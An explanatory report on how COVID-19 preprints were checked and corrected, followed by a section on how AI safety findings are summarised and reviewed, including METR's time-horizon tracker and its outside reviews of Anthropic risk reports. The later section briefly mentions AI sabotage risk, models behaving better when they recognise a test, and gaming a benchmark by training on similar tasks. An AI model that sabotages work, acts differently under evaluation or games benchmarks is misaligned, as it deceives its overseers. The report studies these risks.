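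Authors noticed little overall change in the speed of journal review. Rzayeva, Henriques and colleagues (2023), in *The experiences of COVID-19 preprint authors*, asked authors to compare the review of their COVID-19 paper with their earlier experience. Review was shorter for 36% and longer for 39%. Publication after acceptance was more often faster (47%) than slower (22%), so publishers seem to have saved more time in production than in review. Many of the papers probably went to journals outside the initiative, so the survey is a poor test of the volunteer pool.

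### How much feedback authors received

Most preprints never went through an organised review, but their authors could still hear from readers. Rzayeva and colleagues emailed a survey to 11,402 authors who had posted COVID-19 preprints in 2020 on bioRxiv, medRxiv, arXiv or the chemistry server ChemRxiv. About 7% took part and 673 completed the survey. Only 31% of them named getting feedback as a main reason for posting a preprint, compared with 86% who named sharing their work early.

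Feedback reached 53% of the respondents. More than half of it (55%) was private:

| Channel | Share of feedback |
|---|---|
| Email to the author | 42% |
| Comment on the preprint server | 20% |
| Social media | 19% |
| Meetings with colleagues | 13% |
| Peer review platform | 3% |

Private comments can help authors improve a paper but cannot warn its other readers. Peer review platforms accounted for very little of the feedback, although reviews from groups like Mount Sinai's may have been counted as comments on the preprint server.

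Researchers who counted public comments found rates well below 53%. Rzayeva and colleagues cite one study in which 18% of COVID-19 preprints on bioRxiv and 12% of those on medRxiv had comments, and another in which 8% of medRxiv preprints did. These studies left out emails and conversations, which explains much of the gap.

Authors who had received feedback were probably more willing to answer questions about it, which would explain some of the rest. The survey's figures imply that about 29% of the bioRxiv authors and 20% of the medRxiv authors who replied had received a comment on the server. Both rates are about 1.6 times those found by counting comments on COVID-19 preprints, though some comments may have arrived after that count. If the survey did over-represent authors who had received feedback, fewer than 53% of all COVID-19 preprint authors received any.

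Most of the feedback was also brief. Only 25% of authors who received any, about 13% of all respondents, described it as detailed. The rest included small corrections, thanks, ideas for further research and requests to cite someone else's work. In two earlier studies of preprint servers, only 11–12% of comments resembled a journal referee's report.

Journal review led to major changes much more often:

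| Authors who made major changes | After preprint feedback | After journal review |
|---|---|---|
| To the results, among all 673 respondents | 1.9% | 10.1% |
| To the results, among those who received such comments and answered the question | 5.3% | 19.1% |
| To the discussion or conclusions, among all 673 respondents | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| To the discussion or conclusions, among those who received such comments and answered the question | 7.8% | 21.2% |

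The rows for all respondents exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of comment, because more papers had been through journal review than had received preprint feedback. Among authors who received comments, journal review was still about three to four times as likely as preprint feedback to lead to major changes. Referees usually write more detailed reports, and authors risk rejection if they ignore a referee but not if they ignore an email from a stranger.

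More changes do not necessarily mean that referees caught more errors. The major changes after journal review were mainly further analyses, clearer presentation and reorganisation. Authors also decided which changes were "major", and they are not the best judges of whether their own papers still contain serious mistakes.

### The HIV preprint: withdrawn within two days

A survey of typical preprints doesn't show how the public reacted to the most alarming ones. On 31 January 2020, researchers in Delhi posted a preprint on bioRxiv about the new coronavirus's spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. They claimed that four short stretches of it had an "uncanny" similarity to proteins in HIV, and suggested that this was unlikely to be a coincidence. Many readers took this to mean someone had engineered the virus.

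Scientists quickly objected on social media and in comments on the preprint. Some of the stretches that resembled HIV were only six amino acids long, and matches that short are common. Proteins are built from 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20⁶, or 64 million, possible sequences of six. In a hypothetical database of one billion amino acids, any particular sequence of six would appear by chance about 16 times. Critics found the same stretches in many other organisms, so the similarity to HIV was no evidence of a link.

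The authors withdrew the preprint within 48 hours, according to Watson (2022), in *Rise of the preprint*. No organised review in the earlier sections was as fast. The claim was so startling that many biologists wanted to check it, and any of them could repeat the search in minutes because the genetic sequences were in public databases.

Watson judged that the withdrawal did little to stop the conspiracy theories that the preprint had inspired. bioRxiv began to display a warning on all its COVID-19 preprints that they should not guide health-related behaviour, but the warning did not identify which preprints were wrong. Critics also attacked a preprint on antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, which suggested that infections were more common and less serious than feared, but a peer-reviewed journal later published the study.

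### The Marseille study: criticised in days, retracted after years

In March 2020, a team in Marseille led by Didier Raoult reported that hydroxychloroquine cleared the coronavirus from patients' noses and throats. A journal accepted the paper less than a day after submission. The team gave the drug to 26 patients but analysed only 20. By the sixth day, 14 of the 20 (70%) tested negative, compared with two of 16 untreated patients (12.5%).

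Within days, critics pointed out that three of the other six had gone to intensive care, one had died, one had left hospital and one had stopped treatment because of nausea. If all six counted as failures, the success rate would fall from 70% to 54%, still well above 12.5%, so the missing patients alone do not explain the result. More seriously, the team had not assigned patients at random. Some of the untreated patients were at other hospitals and others had refused the drug, so the groups could have differed in many ways. A negative swab also does not show that a patient is less likely to die.

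Anyone could find these faults by reading the paper, but the criticism had little immediate effect. Watson reports that prescriptions rose sharply, mostly written by doctors who had never prescribed the drug before, and were still above normal nine months later. By then RECOVERY and the other large trials had found no benefit.

An independent review published in July 2020 found major methodological shortcomings, but the journal did not retract the paper until December 2024. The team behind the HIV preprint had agreed to withdraw it, but Raoult's team defended their paper, and outside critics had no way to force a correction.

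### Surgisphere: fake data in two leading journals

Readers could find the Marseille paper's faults in its text, but outsiders could not see the data supplied by Surgisphere, a small American company. Surgisphere claimed to hold the electronic records of COVID-19 patients in hundreds of hospitals around the world.

The database first gained influence through a preprint posted on the SSRN server in early April 2020, which used Surgisphere's data and suggested that ivermectin improved survival. Carlos Chaccour, a malaria researcher in Barcelona, was alarmed that it included more African patients than there were known cases in all of Africa at the time. Before the preprint disappeared in May, a report to the Peruvian government cited it in recommending ivermectin, and Peru made the drug national policy the following week. Watson reports that Bolivia, Venezuela, India, South Africa and Slovakia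 followed. Peru later reversed its policy.

Two leading medical journals also published papers based on the database. On 1 May, the New England Journal of Medicine published one about heart disease and blood pressure drugs. On 22 May, The Lancet published one that covered about 96,000 patients and linked hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine to a higher risk of death. Three days later, WHO announced that it had paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its Solidarity trial.

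Outside researchers soon noticed impossible figures. The Lancet paper reported 73 deaths in Australian hospitals by 21 April, when the official national total was 67. On 28 May, more than 100 researchers published an open letter that questioned the data and called for an independent check. Surgisphere refused to give independent reviewers access to its raw data, and both journals retracted their papers on 4 June. Investigations later found that the data were fake.

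The Lancet paper was retracted only 13 days after publication. WHO had resumed its trial the day before, but investigators had lost more than a week of recruitment because of data that probably never existed.

Chaccour and the Lancet paper's critics used the same simple check: they compared the number of patients or deaths with official counts. The journals' referees could have done this too, but it could show only that something was wrong. Without the hospital records, nobody outside Surgisphere could tell whether the company had made a mistake or invented its patients. Its refusal to share them was decisive because the journals treated it as a reason to retract.

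Later pooled trials found that hydroxychloroquine had no benefit and possibly caused a small increase in deaths, so the fake study was roughly right about the direction of the drug's effect. The critics were still right to challenge it, because nobody could have learned the drug's effects from Surgisphere's data. The drug's supporters could cite the retraction as evidence that researchers were biased against it. The Lancet later tightened its peer review of studies that use large sets of patient records.

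## How many errors each method caught, and how fast

The Lancet retracted its Surgisphere paper 13 days after publishing it, while Elgazzar's ivermectin preprint stayed online for eight months. The main errors from the six cases compare as follows:

| Error | Appeared | Flagged | Who flagged it | Check | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus protein "similar to HIV" | 31 January 2020 | Within two days | Scientists online | Searched public databases for the same sequences | Authors withdrew the preprint |
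| Studies counted presymptomatic people as asymptomatic | Early 2020 | 29 April 2020 | Bern living review team | Asked whether investigators had followed people up | The team left such studies out of its estimate |
| Prediction models with inflated accuracy | Early 2020 | Early April 2020 | Wynants and her colleagues | A 20-question checklist | The team advised against using the models, but developers repeated the faults |
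| Marseille hydroxychloroquine study | March 2020 | Within days | Outside critics | Read the methods | Prescriptions still rose; the journal retracted the paper in December 2024 |
| Claims that hydroxychloroquine helped hospital patients | March 2020 | June 2020 | RECOVERY's investigators | A large randomised trial | WHO advised against the drug in December 2020 |
| Surgisphere's Lancet paper | 22 May 2020 | By 28 May 2020 | More than 100 researchers | Compared deaths with official counts | The Lancet retracted it on 4 June |
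| Yan report | 14 September 2020 | By 18 September 2020 | A virologist in the press, then Johns Hopkins and the overlay journal | Expert reading | Zenodo kept it online |
| Elgazzar's ivermectin trial | 13 November 2020 | July 2021 | Lawrence, Brown and Sheldrick | Inspected the text and patient records | Research Square withdrew it; Hill's team redid its meta-analysis |

Most of the people who first caught a bad paper had no assigned role in checking it. Lawrence was a student, and the critics of the HIV preprint had read it online. Living review teams were better at finding faults that many papers shared, because they asked the same questions of every paper. The drug review teams helped settle the hydroxychloroquine question mainly by adding large trials as these appeared, not by finding mistakes in the small ones.

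Nobody can calculate a success rate from this table, because errors that everyone missed can't appear in it. Mount Sinai's journal club has no row because it did not report how many errors its members found.

### Four steps from flaw to correction

Criticism prevents harm only if someone examines the paper, notices the flaw, does so before people use the finding, and persuades those people to act. The chance that all this happens is the product of four shares, each measured among the papers that passed the step before. **The numbers in this example are invented:**

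examined × noticed × in time × acted on = 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.06

Out of 100 seriously flawed preprints, reviewers examine 40 and notice the flaw in 20. They publish their criticism in time for 10, and users act on it for six. If reviewers noticed the flaw in every paper they examined, users would act on criticism of 12 preprints instead of six. If reviewers instead took longer over each paper and noticed 75% of flaws but examined only 20 papers, that number would fall to between four and five.

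The real cases failed at different steps. Several review teams examined Elgazzar's trial without noticing the signs of fabrication. Critics quickly recognized that the Yan report was unsound, but only after millions of people had heard about it on television. Critics of the Marseille study correctly identified its problems within days, but doctors prescribed the drug anyway.

### How many papers anyone examined

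Sciety listed 549 preprints for Rapid Reviews: COVID-19 and its successor, equal to about 1.4% of the roughly 40,000 COVID-19 preprints posted by April 2021. Sciety's later, higher count would make it 1.7%. Both percentages are best treated as rough upper limits on the journal's coverage, because some of its reviews were about other diseases and authors kept posting COVID-19 preprints after April 2021.

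The journal's coverage of influential preprints was certainly higher, since its students looked for papers in the news. Many other preprints had little influence. Añazco, Nicolalde and colleagues (2021), in *Publication rate and citation counts for preprints released during the COVID-19 pandemic*, followed 5,061 preprints posted between January and May 2020 and found that 62% had no citations by that August. Some were only ten weeks old by then, so the share probably fell later. Still, a journal that reviews the most discussed 1% of preprints can cover much more than 1% of what people read.

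Public comments also went to a minority of papers. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared 184 preprints with their journal versions and found that only 28 (15%) had received any comments on the server. Preprints whose abstracts the authors later reworded completely had about ten times as many comments as those with unchanged abstracts, but the confidence interval ran from 1.2 to 98. There was no such link when people judged how much the meaning had changed. There is therefore little evidence that commenters picked out the papers most in need of correction.

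Popularity is also a poor guide to which trials matter in a meta-analysis. A small trial can shift the pooled result even if few people discuss it, so someone has to check the unpopular trials too, as living review teams routinely did.

### The same 500 trials, checked in two ways

*Post-publication peer review and the identification of methodological and reporting issues* (Davidson, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2025) compared living reviewers with public commenters across 500 randomised trials of COVID-19 drugs from the COVID-NMA living review. The researchers collected the review team's ratings for risk of bias and selective reporting, then searched for comments on three preprint servers and on PubPeer, a website where anyone can criticise published research.

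| Result | COVID-NMA reviewers | Public commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Trials assessed or commented on | 479 (96%) | 74 (15%) |
| Trials with a problem the authors could easily fix | 391 (78%) | 46 (9%) |
| Incomplete reporting | 247 (49%) | 29 (6%) |
| Selective reporting of results | 261 (52%) | About 1% |
| Errors | Not a category | 23 (5%) |
| Faults in statistical analysis | Not a category | 14 (3%) |

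The last four rows count only problems that authors could fix by reporting the trial more clearly or fully.

Living reviewers raised problems in far more trials, but most of these were gaps in the report and did not show that the result was wrong. In 30% of trials, for example, the authors gave too little information about patients who switched groups or took other treatments. In 48%, they reported a result that was not listed in any available analysis plan. Reviewers could raise this problem with a trial that reported deaths, even if its count was correct.

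Commenters examined fewer trials but could raise any kind of problem, including fraud. The sample may also understate their success. COVID-NMA removed retracted trials from its review, so the sample probably lacked some of the papers that critics had gotten retracted.

The median comment on a preprint came 10 days after posting, and the middle half came between two and 65 days after. The median for journal articles was 29 days, which is probably an underestimate because PubPeer gives only the month of a comment, and Davidson and colleagues dated each one to the first day of that month.

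Authors rarely responded in public to either group, replying to comments on only seven trials. COVID-NMA published its ratings with reasons but had no established way to send them to authors, which Davidson and colleagues called a wasted opportunity. The median gap between preprint and journal article was 121 days for the 109 trials in *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles of COVID-19*, so reviewers who emailed their concerns promptly could have reached many authors before the final version.

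### How much there was to catch

Missing 98% of preprints would matter little if nearly all of them were sound. Researchers have tried to estimate how many were unreliable by checking how much they changed between posting and journal publication.

Brierley and colleagues had four people compare the abstracts of preprints with those of their journal versions published by the end of April 2020. A main conclusion changed distinctly in 17.2% of COVID-19 papers and 7.2% of other papers. Only one of the 184 articles contradicted its preprint. Authors most often changed an abstract by adding new findings, so 17.2% is not an error rate. The sample was also unusual, because only 4% of the COVID-19 preprints posted by then had reached a journal, and those in the sample had typically taken 19 days to do so.

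Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19*, followed 152 trials posted as preprints in 2021. By October 2022, 119 had appeared in journals, with a median wait of 186 days. The preprint and journal versions differed in outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions for 65 of these trials (55%), but usually by very little. Where the main odds ratio changed, the journal figure was typically 1.01 times the preprint figure.

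The conclusion changed in two of the 119 trials. In one, the authors withdrew the preprint because of errors in their analysis, and the journal version no longer reported a benefit. In the other, the preprint reported no significant benefit, but the journal version reported a benefit after the authors changed their statistical method. That may have been a correction or a new mistake, so a change between versions does not always mean peer review improved the paper.

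The gap between 17% and 2% is largely because Brierley and colleagues counted any distinct change in a main conclusion, while Bai and colleagues counted only switches between benefit and no benefit.

*Comparison of effect estimates* is even more reassuring about drug trials. Of the 109 pairs, 81 matched on every outcome examined, nine had slightly different estimates, and no conclusions changed. But the researchers left out 13 trials whose preprints gave interim results, which are more likely to change as more patients join. An earlier study from the same group, *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints*, concluded that the evidence was "not stable over time". The conclusion in the abstract changed in 24% of its 139 studies, but it covered only the first months of the pandemic and also counted changes between preprint versions.

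A different test is whether preprints exaggerate compared with other researchers' trials of the same treatment. Davidson (2024), in *Integration of Various Types of Information in Living Systematic Reviews*, her doctoral thesis, used 37 meta-analyses that contained both kinds of paper, 44 preprints and 70 journal articles in all. For each meta-analysis, she calculated:

ratio = odds ratio from the preprints / odds ratio from the journal articles

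The 37 ratios had a combined average of 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 1.09. A ratio below 1 means that preprints reported larger benefits than journal trials. If the journal trials of a drug gave an odds ratio of 0.80, we would expect the preprints to give about 0.70, with an interval from 0.57 to 0.87.

CRESS, the Paris research centre where Davidson did this work, described the result as no compelling evidence of a difference. That description is fair, but the interval is also compatible with considerable exaggeration in preprints. At least half of the meta-analyses contained only two trials, so the comparison was often between one preprint and one article.

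### Why matching versions can both be wrong

A preprint and its journal article normally have the same authors and data, so the two versions will agree even if the patients were invented. Referees rarely see patient records, and Surgisphere's data passed peer review at two leading journals.

Peer review can also miss less dramatic faults. Kapp, Esmail and colleagues presented *Assessment and Comparison of Preprints and Peer-Reviewed Publications of Reporting Characteristics* at the Peer Review Congress, a conference on research publishing. They examined 251 reports of COVID-19 drug trials, 130 of them preprints, and matched 78 of the preprints to later articles. Reporting did not improve much after peer review. Across all the reports, only 14% described harms adequately. In 49% of trials, the main outcome in the report did not match the one the investigators had registered, and only 15% of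 those reports disclosed the switch. If an outcome switch appears in both the preprint and the article, a comparison of the two will count it as agreement.

One researcher assessed most of these trials alone, according to the full paper, *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials*. But two people assessed a random sample, and their agreement was high.

In her thesis, Davidson found more discrepancies by comparing the final reports of 117 trials with the results their investigators had posted in official trial registries. Every outcome matched in only 12% of trials, and the main outcome matched in 68%. The analysis was preliminary, and some mismatches were harmless, such as a minor outcome that appeared in only one place. But in 37% of trials, the number of patients with some outcome differed between the two records. Each trial's own staff supplied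 both sets of figures, so either at least one was wrong or the two counts used different rules.

Comparisons of preprints with articles also leave out every preprint that never reached a journal. Llor, Moragas and Maier (2022), in *Evaluation of Publication of COVID-19–Related Articles Initially Presented as Preprints*, checked 3,343 COVID-19 preprints posted to medRxiv's infectious diseases section in 2020. By October 2022, 52.1% had appeared in journals, barely up from 51.2% seven months earlier. Añazco and colleagues had found a rate of only 5.7% in August 2020 and suspected that low quality was part of the reason. The higher rate in 2022 suggests that many of the preprints they counted as unpublished were still awaiting publication.

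The unpublished half is probably weaker on average, though not necessarily wrong, since authors may abandon a sound preprint because larger studies have superseded it. In Bai and colleagues' sample, trials at low risk of bias were about three times as likely as high-risk trials to reach a journal in any given period (interval 1.7 to 5.3). The reassuring comparisons therefore cover a larger share of the better preprints than of the worse ones.

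### What retractions can and cannot show

Authors withdrew two of the 152 trial preprints in Bai and colleagues' sample (1.3%) because of errors in analysis. Two more were under investigation over methods and ethics. Both counts depend on whether anyone checked the preprints for problems.

Retraction counts also depend on how long researchers wait before counting. Bai and colleagues followed the trials for at most 21 months. The journal that published the Marseille study, one of the best-known flawed papers of the pandemic, took more than four years to retract it, so a count made in 2022 would have missed it. Chang Xu and colleagues' total of 1,330 retracted trials covers all of medicine, so it does not give a rate for COVID-19.

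### Two readings of the record

On a favourable reading, most preprints were sound and critics responded quickly to the worst. Critics published objections to the HIV preprint, the Surgisphere paper and the Yan report within a week of each appearing. The trial comparisons support this view for the main results of drug trials that reached journals.

The RoRI report gave an unfavourable assessment, describing efforts to review preprints as "small-scale and experimental". *Scholarly Communication in Times of Crisis (Report)*, a summary by the standards organisation NISO, lists this among the report's main conclusions, along with a call for more investment in preprint review platforms. Organisers and supporters of the COVID-19 Rapid Review Initiative wrote the RoRI report, so they had reason to want more investment, but not to play down what such projects had achieved.

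RoRI's conclusion about scale is hard to dispute, because one of the best-funded new journals reviewed less than 2% of preprints. The favourable reading is right that criticism came quickly when a claim was famous and outsiders could check it. It is much less convincing for fabricated data and for preprints that never reached a journal.

Public data made finding errors much faster. Waltman and colleagues reported in 2022 that researchers had generally not kept their promises to share COVID-19 data other than genome sequences. Access to those sequences helped critics of the HIV preprint. But Elgazzar's patient records were public too, so sharing data helps only if someone has a reason to examine it.

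Outsiders cannot tell how well preprint reviewers spotted errors compared with journal referees, because journals published the referees' reports for only 3.4% of the COVID-19 papers in Brierley and colleagues' sample.

### False alarms

Reviews can also undervalue or exclude sound work. One of the overlay journal's four reviewers gave the Solidarity trial a lukewarm rating, although its main findings held up. Critics of the Santa Clara antibody preprint may have been too harsh, but its later publication in a journal does not settle whether they were. Cochrane's rule against late registration probably excluded some honest ivermectin trials along with the suspect ones.

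Routine ratings probably produced many more false alarms. COVID-NMA's reviewers raised at least one problem in 89% of trials. In 24%, the investigators had not properly explained how they kept doctors from knowing which treatment the next patient would get. Some of them will have done this correctly but failed to describe it. The reviewers' warning was reasonable given the information they had, but a reader could take it to mean that the trial was unreliable.

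The rate of false alarms is unknown for public comments too, because Davidson and colleagues did not check whether the commenters were right. Even a modest rate could be a problem if serious flaws are uncommon. In another invented example, 50 of 1,000 preprints are seriously flawed. Reviewers flag 40 of these, but also 95 (10%) of the 950 sound ones. About 70% of their 135 warnings are therefore wrong.

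Readers can judge a paper for themselves if its critics give a testable reason, as the Lancet paper's critics did with the Australian death count. If readers see only the word "misleading" or a red mark for risk of bias, they have to trust the reviewer.

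## How AI safety findings are summarised and checked now

AI safety researchers study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Like COVID-19 researchers, they often publish before peer review. There is also little time to check their work, because many findings concern a single AI model that its developer soon replaces. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

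### Where findings appear

Many researchers post preprints on arXiv, whose moderators screen papers but do not peer review them. With each major model, developers usually publish a system card, a long document about the model's abilities and safety tests, and some also publish separate risk reports. Research institutes put reports on their own websites. Other findings appear only on company blogs or on discussion sites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. In *Hello World*, the first post on its alignment blog, OpenAI promised to share sketches and notes that it would not otherwise have published.

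Early posts like these can reveal results that might otherwise have stayed unreported, as the unpublished hydroxychloroquine trials nearly did. But a reviewer who searched only arXiv would miss the system cards, institute reports and forum posts. Developers also have no equivalent of a trial registry, where investigators record a study before they run it, so outsiders can't tell how many tests a company ran but didn't report.

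arXiv has made one kind of summary harder to publish. Since 31 October 2025, its moderators have accepted review articles and position papers in computer science only after a journal or conference has peer reviewed and accepted them. The moderators were receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than annotated lists of papers, which language models make easy to produce. The rule does not affect ordinary research papers. However, it would stop a new review team from posting its early versions as preprints, as the Bern team did in 2020. A team in computer science would need a journal's approval first, or a different server.

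### Three summaries with regular updates

Three projects come closest to living reviews. The International AI Safety Report summarises research on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of risks that others have described. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, runs a tracker of the length of tasks that AI models can complete.

| | International AI Safety Report | MIT AI Risk Repository | METR's tracker |
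|---|---|---|---|
| Who updates it | More than 100 independent experts | A research team at MIT | METR's staff |
| How often | Yearly, with two shorter Key Updates in 2025 | Versions in April and December 2025 | 15 additions of new models from March 2025 to May 2026 |
| How material gets in | Experts choose the studies | The team collects published lists and classifications of risks | METR tests the models itself |
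| How it grades evidence | In words, without a fixed scale | It does not | Confidence intervals and a warning about the highest values |

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026, just over a year after the first. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, chairs it, and more than 30 countries nominated people to its advisory panel. The report contains no policy recommendations, so it resembles the evidence summary behind a living guideline, without the guideline. The Key Updates filled part of the gap between editions. The second update, on technical safeguards and risk management, appeared on 25 November 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025).

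With so many contributors, a single group's opinions are unlikely to dominate. But this is an expert summary and not a systematic review, because the writers do not search by a stated protocol or rate each finding on a scale like GRADE. So a reader cannot easily check whether the writers missed a study, or compare how confident they are in two findings.

In *Repository Updates* (2024), the MIT AI Risk Repository team called its repository a "living database" and planned to update it every quarter of 2025. The repository's list of updates shows only April and December for that year, so the team seems to have missed its target, as most of the Cochrane teams missed theirs. The December version added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories, bringing the total to more than 1,700 coded risks, according to the team's *Repository Update* (2025). The new material included government and industry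 reports as well as preprints, according to McCarron's *New Updates to the MIT AI Risk Repository*.

The total counts descriptions of risks, and several frameworks may describe the same risk in different words. Even a risk that appears in all of them may have little evidence behind it. Reviewers can use the repository to check whether they have missed a topic, but not to judge which risks deserve the most concern.

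The MIT researchers have since extended their methods to more than 1,000 documents about AI governance, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). The Bern team, by contrast, narrowed its question when it could not keep up.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tracker is the most frequently updated of the three, and its method is the easiest to check. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives each AI model six attempts at every task. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it should complete half the time. METR finds this point by fitting a curve, which can be written as:

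chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a hypothetical model with a horizon of two hours and b equal to 1 would have a 67% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon would be 30 minutes.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported the first results in March 2025. It found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR added OpenAI's o3 to its results that April, and a later version of the paper gives o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes. One of the paper's main authors wrote in a post for METR (2026) that many people overstated the precision of the measurements, and explained that the horizon is not the length of time an AI can work alone.

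A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks overall, but not on half of each kind. According to METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, and always failed on another third. The average hides large differences between tasks, as the Bern team's average did between studies.

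The curve is also hard to place when a model solves nearly every task. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR had just enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Only five of those 31 had measured human times. METR used estimates for the others, so part of the uncertainty is in the task times themselves and does not show up in a model's number of successes.

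METR is open about these limits. In May 2026 it added a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable. It names recent models that have no result yet, explains that it gives priority to tests used to assess risks from autonomous AI, and warns readers not to treat the tracker as a complete record. It also dates every change, so a reader checking the tracker on 2 September 2026 could see that METR had added nothing since 8 May. Readers of many COVID-19 living reviews could not tell when those reviews had last been updated.

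On 20 November, METR published a broader set of tests in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The Newsroom America article gives the doubling time in METR's original time horizon plot as four months, but the original paper gave seven.

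### What outsiders found in METR's data

METR publishes its raw data and code, so critics can repeat the calculation. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) repeated it for 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the time a task takes people. He found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR had assumed.

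A rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. For the early part of the trend, Lee gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 40 minutes for o1, released 21 months later. Most of that gain falls in the easy range, so it probably took less improvement than a tenfold rise at longer times, which would look the same on METR's chart.

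The forum post *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 of METR's tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the best models at the time. A developer could therefore raise its result considerably by training on a few similar problems. METR's larger collection of tasks reduces this weakness but does not remove it.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objected that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed too few people, drawn from its own circle. He concluded that the results reveal almost nothing about whether AI will replace human workers. His objections are good reasons to distrust the exact number of hours. METR also notes that its testers probably took longer than experts who know a project well, and that models did worse on messier tasks. But Witkin's conclusion goes too far, because later models succeed on tasks that earlier models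 failed, and that comparison doesn't depend on the human timings.

Some of this criticism reaches METR. When a LessWrong member built an alternative statistical model of the data, a statistician who works with METR replied that the member's way of calculating the 80% horizon was correct. But as with preprints, such attention goes mainly to famous results.

### Outside reviews of developers' risk reports

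Developers also ask outsiders to review their safety claims, which is the closest current practice to preprint review. By November 2025, METR had reviewed an early risk report from Anthropic (METR, 2025). METR does not accept payment for this work, although companies give it free access to their models. Refusing payment protects its reviewers from one conflict of interest, but they still depend on developers for access.

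Anthropic sent METR a report, dated 11 February 2026, on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR (2026) published its review 29 days later. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but thought several of the supporting arguments were weak. It disagreed mainly about Anthropic's tests for harmful tendencies, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

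The review came after the model's release. METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use are reasonable evidence about Claude Opus 4.6, but nobody has such evidence when a company is deciding whether to release a model.

A second review, published in May, covered the risk that Anthropic's models could automate research and development. METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low, but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its conclusion on later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Separating the two judgements lets readers accept the conclusion and still ask for better evidence next time.

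Unlike most preprint reviewers, METR's reviewers had access to unpublished material, and they caught a counting error that readers of the report could not have found. The company then revised its draft, and METR published its reviews of both versions, so anyone can see what changed after the criticism.

### When a developer controls the evidence

The largest of these reviews came out on 5 November 2026. In August, Anthropic had reported that it did not believe its models had crossed a line it had set itself, at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR spent 11 weeks examining that claim with access to Anthropic's internal data, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.)

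METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. On a simple reading, AI alone would have made progress 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast, slightly below the line, but the range extends well above and below it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not describe herself as one of the investigators, thought Anthropic had already crossed the line, according to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The published figures give clearer grounds for seriously doubting Anthropic's August claim than for concluding that the company had or had not crossed the line.

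Readers cannot settle the matter themselves because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other AI developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that it had accepted redactions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

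Some of the remaining evidence is weak. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That figure came from informal polls and interviews, and METR had criticised Anthropic's earlier survey partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. The benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), are better evidence, but they do not show what caused the faster rise.

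Independent people examined this data, unlike Surgisphere's. But readers can't open the data themselves, as they could with Elgazzar's trial, so they have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most.

METR also wants to compare companies. In late 2025 it planned to combine its assessments of individual developers into regular public assessments of the whole industry. Its first Frontier Risk Report covers February and March 2026 and came out on 19 May, about seven weeks after that period ended.

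### Venues that review papers

Machine learning papers go through more conventional peer review. Many conferences run it on OpenReview, a website where the organisers can publish referees' reports and authors' replies. ICLR, one of the largest conferences, publishes these even for rejected papers. Readers can see criticism that a medical journal would usually keep private. But conferences have annual deadlines and review only the papers that authors submit, and companies do not submit system cards.

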